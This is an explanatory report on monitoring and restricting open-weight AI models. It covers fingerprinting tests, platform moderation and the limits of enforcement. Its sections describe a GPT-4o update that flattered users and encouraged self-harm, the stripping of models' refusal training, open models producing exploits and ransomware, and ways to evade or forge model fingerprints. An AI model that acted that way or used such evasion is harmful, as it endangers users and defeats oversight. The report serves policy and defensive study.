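# Monitoring and Restricting Open AI Models on Private Computers: Feasibility, Enforcement and the Cost in Surveillance

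## What open AI models are and where control could be applied

An open-weight AI model is a model that anyone may download in the form of its weights, the numbers set in training. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are examples. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it, change it and run it on a private machine, and neither the maker nor a government sees what happens there.

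That last fact is an obstacle to every proposal to detect, restrict or ban such models. How well any of them could work depends on what a download contains, what kind of machine it needs, and who stands between the maker and the user.

### Code, weights and inference software

The phrase "open-source AI code" covers three different things. Training code makes a model by passing enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusting the network's numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. The weights are the final values of those numbers. Inference software loads the weights and runs the trained model to get outputs, a process called inference.

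A model's capability is in its weights. Training code is of little use without the data and the very large amount of computing power needed for a training run, and inference software produces nothing without weights to load. The same inference software can also run many different models. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the vLLM project, gives a single command that uses the project's inference program to start Moonshot's Kimi K3 on eight data-centre chips. With a different model name and some other settings, the same program runs a different model. On laptops people often use llama.cpp, which downloads a file of weights once from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and afterwards loads it from disk. A ban on inference software would therefore affect every harmless model as well, and a control aimed at particular dangerous models depends on finding their weights.

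*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers publish the training data and code along with the weights, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Few of the strongest downloadable models qualify. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Missing data and code make a model harder for researchers to reproduce, but this matters little for control because no one needs them to run the model.

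People download open models in large numbers, and they also change them. Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone, according to *What's going on with open weight models* in the newsletter Technically. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small amount of data to alter its behaviour. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits each, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Either one produces a derivative, a new file that differs from the original but keeps most of its abilities. A search for a model is therefore in practice a search for a family of files, many of which the original maker has never seen.

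### What it takes to run one

A simple formula gives the memory that a model's weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the bits used to store each one and divided by 8, since a byte has eight bits. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each therefore takes 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take 16 GB, which is why quantizing to fewer bits matters so much to home users. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits takes 500 GB and needs a small server.

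Running an open model on a laptop is already routine. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory, with no internet connection and no account. The largest, at 26 billion parameters, passed 84 of the 87 checks that all three sizes took, and the smallest passed 80. The checks covered everyday jobs such as pulling data out of sentences and writing short functions. The models failed at more exact work, such as database queries, often enough that the author would test every answer.

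For servers, the formula gives a minimum, because the machine also needs memory for the text in progress and makers often keep some weights at higher precision. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recommends eight Nvidia H200 chips or about 640 GB of memory in total.

The leading open model in late 2026 is larger still. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in November, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Only about 104 billion of them are active at any one step, because the model is made up of many specialised parts, or "experts", and uses a few at a time. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next step may need a different expert. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB. The published file for Kimi K3, its predecessor of the same size, is 1.56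 TB because only the experts are stored at 4 bits. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* puts the average at about 4.5 bits. For Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more than one server for heavy traffic.

No home computer comes near that, but private users can rent such servers from companies such as Runpod. Those who stay with smaller hardware have to use weaker models. In Mozilla's comparison, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The models people run on their own computers are usually not the ones that make headlines, and a control that applies to one may not affect the other at all.

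### What a maker gives up on release

A company that hosts its own model can log requests, check who its customers are, filter requests and ban customers. It can also patch the model when someone finds a fault, or withdraw it altogether. It can do all this because every request passes through its servers, which is not true of requests to a downloaded copy.

Logging is the first control a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can no longer watch for patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open GLM models, wrote the framework together, so it is in part a developer's account of its own position.

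Developers try to prevent harmful use in two ways. They add separate filters that screen requests and answers, but a person running the model at home can leave these out. They also train the model to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can quickly undo that training.

Patches are less effective for open models than for hosted ones. A host can update its one copy and give every customer the new version the same day. A corrected open model helps only those who choose to download it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to do so.

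*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to examine whether a company can withdraw a model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A company can open a closed model at any time, but the change is irreversible. Ending distribution can make an open model much harder to get, as the paper acknowledges, but it does not affect the copies people already have.

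The maker of an open model keeps only contractual control over it, through the licence. Some licences are permissive, while others forbid certain uses or require large businesses to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that much of this has never been tested in court. The maker also can't enforce a licence without being able to find out about the breach.

### How far open models trail closed ones

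The capability gap between open and closed models matters for control because it determines how much time the world has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears and before it is available in an open model that nobody can recall.

Open models are a short distance behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4.

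The gap is wider on hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

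The estimates of three months and six months differ partly because the gap depends on the subject tested. Moonshot's own results, published by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, show Kimi K3.1 Pro beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of command-line work, 65.7 to 58.2, and losing on a test of exploiting software flaws, 74.7 to 100. Some of that weakness is deliberate. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training, and the model solved 81% of the problems on one of the company's internal tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

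The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. One plausible reason is that training data includes public questions or close variants of them. If so, indexes that rely heavily on public tests make open models look somewhat better than they are.

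None of these comparisons counts models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka points out about his own. The evidence suggests that open models that need a server trail the closed models the public can buy by about three months in general work and about half a year in hacking. They probably trail the best closed model in existence by longer.

### Why people want control, and why people want private models

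Four harms come up again and again, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Child sexual abuse imagery is the harm from open models that is plainly happening now. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it synthetically. Image generators tend to be far smaller than the leading language models, so people can make these images without access to a server.

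There are strong demonstrations of open models developing cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

The gravest of the specific fears is that a model with its safeguards removed could teach people to make biological weapons. Makers can reduce this danger before release by keeping the relevant science out of the training data. Unlike a filter run alongside the model, this protection is copied with the file. Casper and colleagues cite work in which it significantly reduced models' knowledge of the subject, but also one attempt, on gpt-oss, that failed.

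The last risk is uncontrolled AI, a system that pursues its own aims and that its operators can no longer correct or stop. Nobody can shut down an open model centrally. Still, Tse and colleagues left this risk out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Tse and colleagues commit to adding the risk if the evidence changes.

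People also have ordinary reasons to run a model in private. No data goes back to a provider, which matters to a hospital or a law firm, and the model works without a reliable internet connection. Users can adapt it to a rare language or a narrow trade, and a provider cannot change or retire it once a business depends on it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to weights, and security teams use open models for defence. Open models can also be cheaper, for attackers as well as legitimate users. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, at list prices.

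Any control is difficult to apply because a hospital and an attacker may be running the same model file with the same program, and outsiders can see neither use because both take place on private computers.

### Where control could be applied

A company or a state could step in at six points between the making of a model and its use on someone's machine.

1. The file itself. Software could recognise a model by its hash, a short code computed from the file, or by a fingerprint, a measurable property of the weights or answers that persists in derivatives. Any measure against particular models needs a test of this kind.
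2. Hosting platforms and networks. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub could flag models or take them down, and network operators could block downloads.
3. Private devices. A program on the user's own computer could search for prohibited models and report what it finds.
4. Chips, data centres and cloud services. The largest models need hardware that few people own, so those who make, sell or rent it could check what it runs, and regulators could attach duties to training above a set amount of computation.
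5. Laws against publishing and exporting weights. These bind the maker before release, while there is still a single copy to control.
6. Laws against possession. These bind everyone who already has the file.

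## How a computer can recognise a given model

Removing a prohibited model from a website or finding one on a laptop requires a way to tell that a file is that model. An exact copy is easy to recognise, but derivatives are harder, and popular models have many of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, collected 693 fine-tuned or quantized variants of five models.

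### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file gives the same code on every machine. An inspector therefore needs only a list of prohibited codes, not copies of the models, and checking a file against a million codes takes hardly longer than checking it against ten. There are about 10^77 possible codes, so false matches are not a practical concern.

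A hash does not show how similar two files are. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so two nearly identical files have unrelated hashes. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its weights and therefore its hash. Even saving the same weights in another file format gives a new hash.

A list containing only Llama 2's hash would miss Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with almost identical weights. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) measured the similarity between the two models' weights at 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match, and their tool mistook Nous-Hermes for Llama 2 saved in another number format. An inspector can add the hash of each derivative that turns up, but anyone can make another derivative in minutes.

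### Marks that a developer puts in

A developer can make a model recognisable before releasing it. In one common method, the developer picks a secret trigger, such as a string of odd characters, and trains the model to give a set reply to it while behaving normally otherwise. Anyone who knows the trigger can later enter it into a suspect model and check for the reply. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this step so that a developer can, with little effort, give each customer a copy with its own mark, which would show whose copy had leaked. This is less useful for an open release, because everyone downloads the same file and the mark can show only which model it is.

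Unmarked models rarely give the set reply by accident. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested triggers from a pool of 1,024 on 14 unmarked public models. For most triggers, the chance of the set reply was well below 10%, and about ten triggers were enough to tell marked and unmarked models apart fairly well.

Marks can't help identify models already in circulation, however, because the developer has to add them before release. Casper and colleagues also cite evaluations in which watermarks meant to show up in a model's output became undetectable after fine-tuning, quantization, merging or pruning (cutting parts out of a model). There is also little sign that developers use marks. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any method for tracing a model's origin in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, although developers might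 use one without reporting it.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A fingerprint is a property that a model acquires in ordinary training, so the developer does not have to prepare it. The most direct method of fingerprinting compares the weights themselves. If two models have the same shape, an inspector can treat each one's weights as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

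Bin Adil and Aamir's tool recognises a model by sampling part of it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB out of roughly 15 GB, always at the same positions. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. A copy of Mistral 7B quantized to about 4 bits had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

Heavy further training can close that gap. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reproduces earlier measurements that put the direct similarity between Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama at only 0.01. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens (word fragments), most of them code. Direct comparison also fails if someone rearranges a model's numbers without changing its answers.

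Zhang and colleagues designed their method, SELF, to withstand both. It uses singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in particular directions. With the right choice of matrices, these numbers stay the same under the usual rearrangements. SELF takes two matrices from each of a model's first eight layers and multiplies them together in two different ways. It keeps the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other, which gives 4,096 numbers per model after scaling. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, and Zhang and colleagues treat a distance below 24 as evidence that one model was derived from the other.

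SELF put a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B at a distance of 0.02 from the original, the official chat version at 0.8 and CodeLlama at 12.7. The nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away. Models closer than 24 count as related, and one heavily pruned relative of Llama 2 was just under that threshold at 23.3. On a benchmark of 65 models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, SELF identified 97.9% of the related models with a false positive rate of 1%. Its overall accuracy was 99.6%, but Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly because it gave the best accuracy on that same benchmark, so accuracy would probably be a little lower on new models.

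An even simpler summary of the weights carries much of this information. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reduces each matrix to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. It then correlates how this number changes from layer to layer in two models. Over more than 110 pairs, models built on a common base scored highest, models of different sizes from the same series came next, and unrelated models scored lowest. A regulator would have to decide how to treat the middle group, meaning pairs like Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which come from the same developer and much the same process but are not copies of each other.

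A high score means little without scores from unrelated models to compare it with. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between such curves for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. People argued over the number for days before someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

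### Fingerprints in the answers

Sometimes an inspector can put questions to a model but cannot read its file, for instance when it runs on someone else's server. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use a very simple statistic for this case. They give two models the same short random prompts and record only the next token that each would write:

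μ = number of prompts on which both models give the same next token ÷ total number of prompts

Nikolić and colleagues leave out prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way. Unrelated models still agree some of the time, so they also compare the suspect with several control models that resemble the listed model but have no link to the suspect. They count the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the listed model significantly more often than with any of the controls.

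Suppose an inspector uses 500 prompts and the suspect agrees with the listed model on 210 of them, so that μ = 0.42. The closest control agrees with the suspect on 120, so that μ = 0.24. The difference is 0.18. Treating the two counts as independent, its standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 500 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.029

The difference is about six standard errors, and one that large would arise by chance less than once in a billion trials. If the suspect had agreed with the listed model on only 125 prompts, its lead over the control would have been 0.01, which is less than half a standard error and too small to count as evidence.

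Nikolić and colleagues ran their test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It identified 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, later ran the same test on 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. Their reported rates imply that it identified 146 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair.

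LLMPrint, a method developed by Hu and colleagues, searches for about 300 prompts on which the original model gives one particular word a slightly higher probability than another. A derivative usually favours the same words, which an unrelated model is unlikely to do consistently. Across five original models, LLMPrint identified between 81% and 98% of derivatives, depending on the model, the kind of change and how much information was available from the suspect model. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 1.5%. The derivatives it missed had often lost much of their ability when they were modified. Finding the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on one graphics chip. Checking a suspect model takes 14 seconds if its word probabilities are available, and 28 minutes if it returns only text.

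*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It selects questions that the listed model consistently and confidently gets wrong, with an answer that few other models choose. Sharing these mistakes suggests that two models are related, just as shared mistakes on a test suggest copying. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the original's answer on 32, and an unrelated model matched it on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, well ahead of four earlier methods on the same data.

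| Method and source | Reads | Tested on | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF, Zhang and colleagues | Weights | 65 models | 97.9% | 1% |
| modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues | Answers | 693 variants of 5 models | 81–98% | 0–1.5% |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% | 1% |
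| Next-token agreement, rerun by Li and colleagues | Answers | 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs | 91% | 0.04% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each team chose its own models. The samples are also small. A method that raised no false alarms in 107 pairs could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), one of the newest studies, used only 120 pairs from 25 models. The models tested are small too. The largest in SELF's benchmark has 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. SELF may well work on large mixture-of-experts models, because it uses a part of the network that they also have, but the benchmark doesn't show this.

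### Independence and family trees

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, ask a narrower question, whether two models started from separate random weights. The units inside a layer have no natural order, and a model works just as before if someone shuffles them consistently. Two models trained from separate random starts therefore end up with their units in unrelated orders. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, while the pairs between independent models follow no such pattern. For each layer, the rank correlation between the two orders gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this orderly between independent models. The test then combines the p-values of all the layers, and for many models the result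 is exact.

The team applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. All 69 related pairs received extremely small p-values, including those involving Llemma, which was derived from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training. The test also correctly identified two models as independent even though the team had trained them on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting point.

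The exact p-value is valid only when the two models share an architecture, and the test can miss a derivative whose units someone has reordered. A second version of the test handles both problems, and can also show which layers of Llama 3.1 8B its developers reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its output behaved like a p-value on 141 independent pairs, but this has not been proved to hold in general.

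Pairwise tests can also be used to rebuild whole family trees, which would be useful because public records of ancestry are so poor. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model but does not check the claim, and more than 60% of its models have no parent listed. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), by Horwitz and colleagues, proposes a map of every public model and its relations, inferred from the weights where documents are missing. Horwitz's team had already rebuilt a graph of more than 500 models in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). Their method links models whose weights are close together and infers which came first from how extreme weights change over successive rounds of training.

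Li and colleagues identify which of two related models is the parent by comparing both with a third model from the same family. The changes that lead from a parent to two of its children point in more or less unrelated directions, but the changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child point in similar directions, because both start by undoing the first child's training. The model from which the directions overlap least is probably the parent. This rule was right in 95.3% of cases on 176 models from 16 families, judged by the ancestry that uploaders had declared.

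When the model on the list is itself a derivative, a test needs to establish which model descends from which and identify the exact parent. If someone fine-tunes a harmless model into a dangerous one, every other descendant of the harmless model is related to the dangerous one, so a test for relatedness alone would flag them all. Direction and exact parentage are harder to establish than relatedness. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a set of questions that separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly but ranked the true parent first for only 19 of 22 suspects.

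### The size of the search

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Taking 2 million as a round number, comparing every model with every other needs

2,000,000 × 1,999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 2 × 10^12 comparisons

Comparing each of 2 million models with a list of 100 prohibited models takes 2 × 10^8 comparisons, ten thousand times fewer than comparing every pair. If one comparison took a thousandth of a second, a single processor would need 63 years to compare every pair and a little over two days to check the list.

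Reading the models takes longer. At two minutes each, Bin Adil and Aamir's rate for a model of 7 billion parameters, 100 machines would need about four weeks to read 2 million models. After that, the inspector would have to read only new uploads. A large website could therefore check its models against a list, but building a complete family tree is not feasible for now. Casper and colleagues also regard heritage inference for a whole platform as intractable with present methods.

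Errors are a more serious obstacle than computing time. At a false positive rate of 1%, 2 × 10^8 comparisons would produce 2 million wrong matches. The rate in Li and colleagues' rerun, one in 2,400, would still produce about 83,000. Zhu and colleagues' exact test suits a search of this size much better, because the inspector could require a p-value below 10^-12 and expect no false matches. But it works only between models of the same architecture, so a practical system would probably use a quick test to pick out candidates and a stricter one to confirm them.

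### Merged, distilled and disguised models

Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by some form of averaging. The parent models are easy to detect when each contributes a substantial share. SELF measured a distance of about 2 between one Japanese merged model and each of its three parents. But SELF and the other methods in the comparison failed to detect TinyLlama in a model that contained only a small share of it.

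Bin Adil and Aamir go further and estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. They can do this because the merged model's weights are roughly a weighted sum of its parents' weights. For a model whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the inspector has to list the candidate parents first, and if the real ones are missing, the method gives shares for more distant ancestors instead.

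A distilled model is trained on the answers of another model, its teacher. It may have acquired much of the teacher's ability without inheriting any of its weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the connection. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scores distilled models as unrelated for this reason, and Zhu and colleagues define them as independent. SELF gives distances below 5 for three models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1, but these are distances to the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek started from, so enforcing a ban on R1 against the distilled models would require other evidence. Tests based on answers are more promising, since a distilled model imitates its teacher's answers, but Casper and colleagues describe this kind of tracing as neglected.

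Deliberate disguise is the least settled problem. Nikolić and colleagues and the Stemma team assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. Hu and colleagues tried evasion and found that someone who knew the exact prompts could escape detection completely, but nearly all suspects remained detectable when the evader knew only the general method. The prompts would therefore have to stay secret, which is difficult if many people use them. With SELF, attempts to train the fingerprint away ruined the model before they moved it past the threshold. Zhu and colleagues' second test still recognised a model after they retrained single layers from scratch. These results suggest that disguise often takes effort or reduces the model's quality. They do not rule out a better disguise, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have already defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

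A dishonest accuser could also try to make an unrelated model look like a copy. Zhang and colleagues showed this with HuRef, an earlier method whose result depends partly on the text that the inspector feeds in. By searching for a suitable text, they raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Tests that use only the weights are harder to manipulate in this way.

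### Why inference software is a poor target

Looking for the software that runs models is no easier than looking for the models themselves, because that software mostly multiplies matrices. In each layer, it multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get y = Wx, and performs a few other standard operations. Computer games, photo editing, speech recognition and weather forecasting rely on the same arithmetic, so a detector that looked for it would flag a large part of ordinary computing.

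An inspector could instead list the hashes of known programs such as llama.cpp. But each new version has a new hash, and a competent programmer can write a basic replacement in less than a thousand lines. A match would also not show which model the program was running.

### Judging whether a model is dangerous

All of these tests compare a suspect model with one already on a list, so they can't detect whether an unlisted model is dangerous. Before adding a model to the list, someone has to run it and measure what it can do, for example in biology or hacking. For an open model, a proper evaluation should also measure what it can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported doing this before release. They list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, and note that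 platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break the platforms' rules.

A model's family is not a reliable guide to whether it is dangerous, either. SELF reports the same distance from the base model, 0.6330, for Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for an "abliterated" Qwen2.5-7B, a version from which someone has stripped the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The distances probably match because the edit did not change the matrices that SELF uses. Whoever keeps the list must therefore decide, for each entry, whether to cover every descendant, including the harmless ones, or only particular versions, in which case someone would have to find and evaluate each new one.

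## Flagging, removing and blocking models online

Most people who run an open model first download it from a website, and the website's owner can delete the page. The dominant site is Hugging Face, which more than 18 million people use to share over 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang runs, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and he writes that it will stay open to every model builder. GitHub mostly hosts code, including inference software and applications built on models. Civitai specialises in image generators.

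### From upload to download

Anyone with an account can upload model weights to Hugging Face, which stores them on a page called a repository. The company scans every file in a repository for malware whenever someone adds or changes one, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning and the company advises the owner to remove the file. Cisco supplies a scanner for every public upload. Protect AI, another supplier, says in *4M Models Scanned* that it has scanned 4 million models since October 2024.

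These scanners look for code that would attack the computer of whoever loads the file. Some formats for storing weights can also contain a program that runs when the file is loaded. The scanners don't measure what the model can do, so a model that writes ransomware on request will pass if its file contains no malicious code. Still, Hugging Face already inspects every upload automatically, and it could compare each file's hash or fingerprint with a list of prohibited models at the same time.

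An owner can also gate a model, requiring users to request access. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes two settings for gated collections. The default admits anyone who agrees to share contact details. The owner can instead choose to approve each request by hand, which lets a careful developer vet researchers. Gating does not stop an owner who wants a harmful model to spread, because the owner decides whether to use it.

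After that, the site depends largely on its users to report problems. Someone who objects to a repository picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, from a short menu and writes an explanation. This opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Public complaints let outsiders see what people have reported, though they may also draw attention to the model.

Hugging Face's staff can respond in several ways short of deletion. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party copy of the rules, they can ask the uploader for changes, remove the model from rankings, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, restrict interactions, disable access or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can submit a complaint.

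### Rules about purpose

Hugging Face forbids sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Uploaders must also act in advance to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform also prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

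GitHub's equivalent rule covers projects that are designed for, or encourage, the use of AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says that moderators judge a project in context. They may look at the project's configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of support its maintainers give.

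Both companies' rules depend heavily on what a project is for. Moderators can often judge that within minutes by reading the description, while testing what a model can do takes far longer. But the uploader writes the description, and many models have no single purpose.

Models with their refusals removed, often called "uncensored" or "abliterated", are the hardest case. They answer harmful requests, but also harmless ones that the original model would have refused unnecessarily. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of a popular tool for making them, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that Hugging Face naturally attracts criminals. He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering finished models to everybody made the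 problem worse. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the scientific basis for the technique, said he felt torn.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled as abliterated for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, the latter available to visitors who accepted some conditions. Models from other uploaders also remained, including one whose page advertised it for offensive hacking and described tests in which it produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. The episode suggests that enforcement is patchy even when uploaders openly state a forbidden purpose.

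### What audits found

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) is the most detailed audit of image models. It first collected every model on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a label that almost always meant the model produced realistic pictures of a particular person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

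They then collected 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. From each variant's name and description, they judged whether it was meant to imitate a real person. They counted 1,884 such models among the 10,191 on Civitai (18%) and 197 among the 5,158 on Hugging Face (4%). About 96% of these models depicted women. For ethical reasons the team generated no images, so the figures reflect only what uploaders advertised and would miss a model whose name and description didn't reveal its purpose.

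Four in five of the "Celebrity" models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a matrix of original weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Uploaders can therefore share only B and A, as a small add-on file for a base model that everyone already has. Hawkins and colleagues found that some add-ons needed only 20 pictures of a person and that, according to one tutorial, an add-on could be made in 15 minutes on a consumer-grade machine. A platform can delete an add-on without touching the base model, whose removal would affect everyone who uses it for anything else.

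When the team studied the two sites, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented, and the researchers concluded that nearly 200 models there probably broke that rule. Civitai mainly restricted the pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could offer a model suited to making sexual images of a real woman as long as the sample pictures were decent.

Civitai was much stricter about models that depict children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing roughly 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. A platform can evidently keep a category of model off its public pages if it has a clear rule and checks uploads before they appear.

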